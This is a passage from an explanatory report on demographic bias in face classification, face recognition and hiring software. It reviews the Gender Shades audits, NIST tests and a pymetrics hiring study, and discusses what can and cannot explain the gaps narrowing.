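| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

The accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. All three products also became more accurate overall, so the companies did not narrow the gaps by making the software worse for lighter-skinned men.

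Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the contrast between the named and unnamed companies only suggests that naming worked. To estimate its effect, researchers would have to subtract the unnamed companies' improvement, which is unknown, from that of the named ones. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women may have been 31.4% all along, or it may have fallen to that level from, say, 50% in 2017. A fall of that size, 18.6 points, would be slightly larger than IBM's, even though Amazon was not named.

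Raji and Buolamwini also did not choose the extra companies at random. They added Amazon because it was promoting face recognition to police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Kairos therefore knew about the criticism too, so it is a poor example of a company unaffected by the audit.

### What could have caused the improvement

New training data is a plausible cause. When IBM announced its update, it said that "AI systems are only as effective as the data they're trained on", and Microsoft made a similar statement. The explanation also fits the laboratory experiments in which more balanced training data narrowed gaps between groups. But the companies did not publish which photographs they had added, or whether they had also changed the model or training method.

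The pattern of improvement doesn't establish whether the companies specifically targeted errors on darker-skinned women. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 93%, and the published figures imply that its error rate for everyone else fell by about nine-tenths as well. Any change that removed nine-tenths of every group's errors would have reduced a 20.8-point gap to about 2 points, even without special attention to darker-skinned women. IBM's error rate fell by 51% for darker-skinned women and by more than 80% for everyone else. Only Face++ reduced its error rate proportionally more for darker-skinned women, by 88% compared with roughly two-thirds for the other groups combined.

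Better data could still explain these figures, because training on photographs of darker-skinned women could also have improved the software's accuracy on other people. But a shrinking gap in percentage points is weak evidence of a targeted fix when the best-served group already has almost no errors to remove.

Face software was also improving generally. In a set of slides, Grother, who works on face recognition testing at NIST, the US standards agency, uses algorithms from one Denver company to illustrate "broad durable gains" between 2017 and 2026. Grother also warns about customers who keep using old algorithms, which lack the later improvements.

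Publicity may have prompted the companies to act, though it does not explain how they changed the software. The auditors had named several competitors at once, so each risked looking worse than the others if it did nothing. But 66 days is a short time to build a new version, so IBM may have begun work before it received the results.

The companies' software might also have improved more on the test than in ordinary use. The auditors had not shared their collection of portraits, but *Gender Shades* gave enough detail for anyone to assemble a similar one, and IBM did. A company that trained or adjusted its software on such a collection could have raised its score without improving as much on other photographs. The re-audit also left out faces that the software failed to detect, so a version that missed more of the difficult faces could have appeared more accurate.

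A reported error rate can depend as much on how the company counts errors as on the software. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%. Its figure is useful to customers who discard all other answers, but misleading for those who use every answer.

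### Tasks that the first audits left out

A later test gives some evidence about whether the improvement carried over to other photographs and tasks. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) collected photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of sex and lighter or darker skin. In October 2019 they tested systems from Microsoft, Amazon (which the second audit had already named) and Clarifai (which neither audit had covered). The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy among the four groups.

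| Company | Gap in labelling sex | Gap in estimating age |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.3 points | 29.5 points |
| Amazon | 0.5 points | 29.1 points |
| Clarifai | 19.1 points | 11.2 points |

Darker-skinned women were the worst-served group in all six cases. Microsoft and Amazon had almost no gap on the task that earlier audits had tested, but a large gap on the age task, which those audits had not tested. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may lead companies to fix only the faults that auditors publish. This is reasonable, but nobody had measured the age gap before the first audit, so it could have been even larger then.

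The small gaps between the sexes are evidence that Microsoft's and Amazon's software also did well on images other than parliamentary portraits. But celebrities are an easy second test because their photographs are common in training data. Microsoft itself had released a dataset covering 100,000 celebrities.

The age results are less certain. Each group contained only 20 people, and the researchers calculated each person's age from the date attached to the upload, which could be later than the date the photograph was taken. An estimate counted as correct if it was within eight years of the calculated age. Clarifai's smaller gap also came with lower accuracy, as only 55% of its age estimates were correct, compared with 74% of Microsoft's.

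A more accurate label also does not necessarily leave people better off. Raji and colleagues object that sorting faces into male and female excludes non-binary people and can reinforce stereotypes even when the software gives the expected answer. They also describe transgender Uber drivers who could not start work because a face analysis system had locked them out of their accounts. The tests in *Gender Shades* could not have revealed that problem because they grouped people only by skin type and by whether they appeared to be men or women.

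### Government tests of face recognition

Labelling a face as male or female is a different task from face recognition. NIST tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. For its 2019 report on demographic differences, it used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, according to NIST's announcement.

Face recognition software produces a false negative when it fails to match two photographs of one person, which might lock someone out of a phone. It produces a false positive when it matches photographs of two different people, which can put an innocent person on a list of suspects. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to false matches by March 2026. It also describes how staff at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid confronted customers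 after false matches. Regulators found higher false-positive rates in shops serving mainly Black and Asian communities and banned the company from using face recognition in its shops for five years.

In the 2019 report, NIST found that false-positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false-negative rates often differed by less than a factor of 3. On good-quality photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for people from Eastern Europe. However, some algorithms developed in China had low false-positive rates for East Asian faces.

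An earlier study by Phillips, Jiang and colleagues, *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, found something similar. It combined eight algorithms from Western countries into one system and five from East Asian countries into another. At the strict settings that security applications need, the Western system recognised white faces better than East Asian ones, and the East Asian system did the opposite.

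These results show that high error rates for East Asian faces are not an inevitable result of how those faces look. An obvious explanation is that the training data included more East Asian faces. But a company in Beijing is also likely to have more East Asian engineers, testers and customers than a company in Seattle, so both its training data and its reviewers differ. Chinese engineers might have noticed false matches between Chinese colleagues, or the training data might have prevented most of those matches before anybody looked. A comparison by country can't separate these explanations, and NIST did not investigate causes.

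NIST continues to publish results for new algorithms in *FRTE Demographics* (Face Recognition Technology Evaluation), whose tables were last updated in March 2025. The tables compare 50 groups, one for each combination of five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. NIST pairs each person with others of the same sex, age band and region, which makes the comparisons harder than random pairing would. The tables give each algorithm's best and worst false-positive rates and the ratio between them.

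NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that its overall false-positive rate is 3 in 100,000. This removes one difficulty with the Gender Shades results, because an algorithm can't narrow the ratio between groups by making fewer false matches overall. Differences between groups can still matter in a large search. Suppose the rate is 1 in 200,000 for one group and 100 times higher, 1 in 2,000, for another. If police compare a photograph with a million photographs of other people from the same group, they should expect about 5 false matches for someone in the first group and 500 for someone in the second.

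NIST now names under-representation in the training data as a possible cause of these differences. It attributes false negatives more to the photographs, for example when poor lighting leaves a dark-skinned face underexposed or a badly aimed camera captures a tall person at an angle. A border agency might therefore reduce false negatives by adjusting its cameras, without changing the algorithm.

The tables also give each algorithm's submission date, so a reader can compare a company's older and newer products and see whether a gap narrowed. They don't list what data the company added or who tested the new version, so a reader can't tell from them why it narrowed.

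### Hiring software that passes in total and fails by position

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how hiring software can appear fair in an audit while disadvantaging people who apply for particular jobs. The study analysed 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The applicants had played online games, made by a company called pymetrics, that were meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. A model for each position then recommended some of the applicants.

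US regulators may investigate when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants was 90% of the rate for white applicants, so the software passed the four-fifths test.

However, the law applies to each job separately. About 82 of the 772 positions with enough Black applicants to analyse failed the test for Black applicants, even after correction for the number of tests. Those positions received 26% of applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, about 47 of 883 positions failed, and those positions received 15% of applications from Asian people. If Black and Asian applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, about 11,500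 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward.

In an interview with Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Bana explains that if software selects too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, the average can look balanced. The extra warehouse selections do not help the group's finance applicants.

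The true number of affected applicants could be higher, because about 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups in the analysis. Bommasani and colleagues also did not test whether the games predict how well people do the job, so their results can't show which model made the better selections.

This study is relevant to training data, though it didn't test a change in data. To train each model, pymetrics used at least 50 of the employer's current staff as examples of good candidates, so a model could reproduce the imbalances of an unrepresentative workforce. The company tried to remove bias from every model before use, and outside researchers whose work it funded found such a safeguard in the seven models they inspected. The later results show that this did not reliably protect actual applicants, possibly because they differed from the people on whom pymetrics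 had checked its models, but the study did not test that explanation.

The study also found that people who applied to many positions were rejected by all of them more often than they would have been if the decisions had been independent. In a simulation of broader job searches, applicants had to try 25 positions, each screened by a model from the same company, to reduce the risk of rejection by all of them below 0.1%. With independent decisions, 10 would have been enough. Reviewers with correlated errors pose a similar problem, but here the common factors were the vendor's methods and the applicants' reused game results, not the demographic make-up of the vendor's staff.

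The University of Washington's November 2026 study of accents, described at the start, is evidence that the bias exists in recent models. It provides less evidence about either safeguard because the researchers did not change the models' training data or the people who had rated their answers. Accurate transcription did not prevent the bias, so adding recordings with accurate transcripts might not be enough to remove it, but the study doesn't show what would.

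### Why no record isolates the review team

No published record appears to show a deployed system's biased outputs before and after its developer changed who reviewed it. The closest case is Microsoft, which created a committee on AI ethics in March 2018, between the publication of Gender Shades and the release of its new software, and also mentioned diversity in hiring as part of its response. But the public record does not show whether different people tested the old and new versions. Microsoft was apparently also changing its data during those months, so even if the testers did differ, either change could explain the improvement.

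One person's background isn't always enough to prevent biased outputs. The founder of Kairos wrote that bias in face recognition mattered to him personally as a minority founder, but the company's software misclassified 22.5% of darker-skinned women in August 2018. He may have had little time to act on the audit, and one company isn't enough evidence of what usually happens.

Companies rarely change only one thing. A developer that recruits more varied reviewers after a scandal will probably also hire more of them, give them more time and tell engineers to take their reports seriously, and any of these changes could improve the product. The users may change as well. If a doctors' surgery replaced Emma's testers and then recorded fewer failed calls, the software might be recognising Yorkshire callers' speech more accurately, or those callers might have given up phoning and started going in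 person.

A company could separate some of these causes by keeping a copy of the old model and training four versions of it, one for each combination of old or new data with fixes from the original or a new review team. Both teams would need the same time and engineering help, so that the comparison did not just measure the effect of extra work. An outside auditor could then score all four versions on examples that neither the engineers nor the reviewers had seen, and report results separately for each subgroup. To learn whether the team's diversity made the difference, the company would need to repeat this with many mixed and uniform teams, as in the red-team trial outlined earlier.
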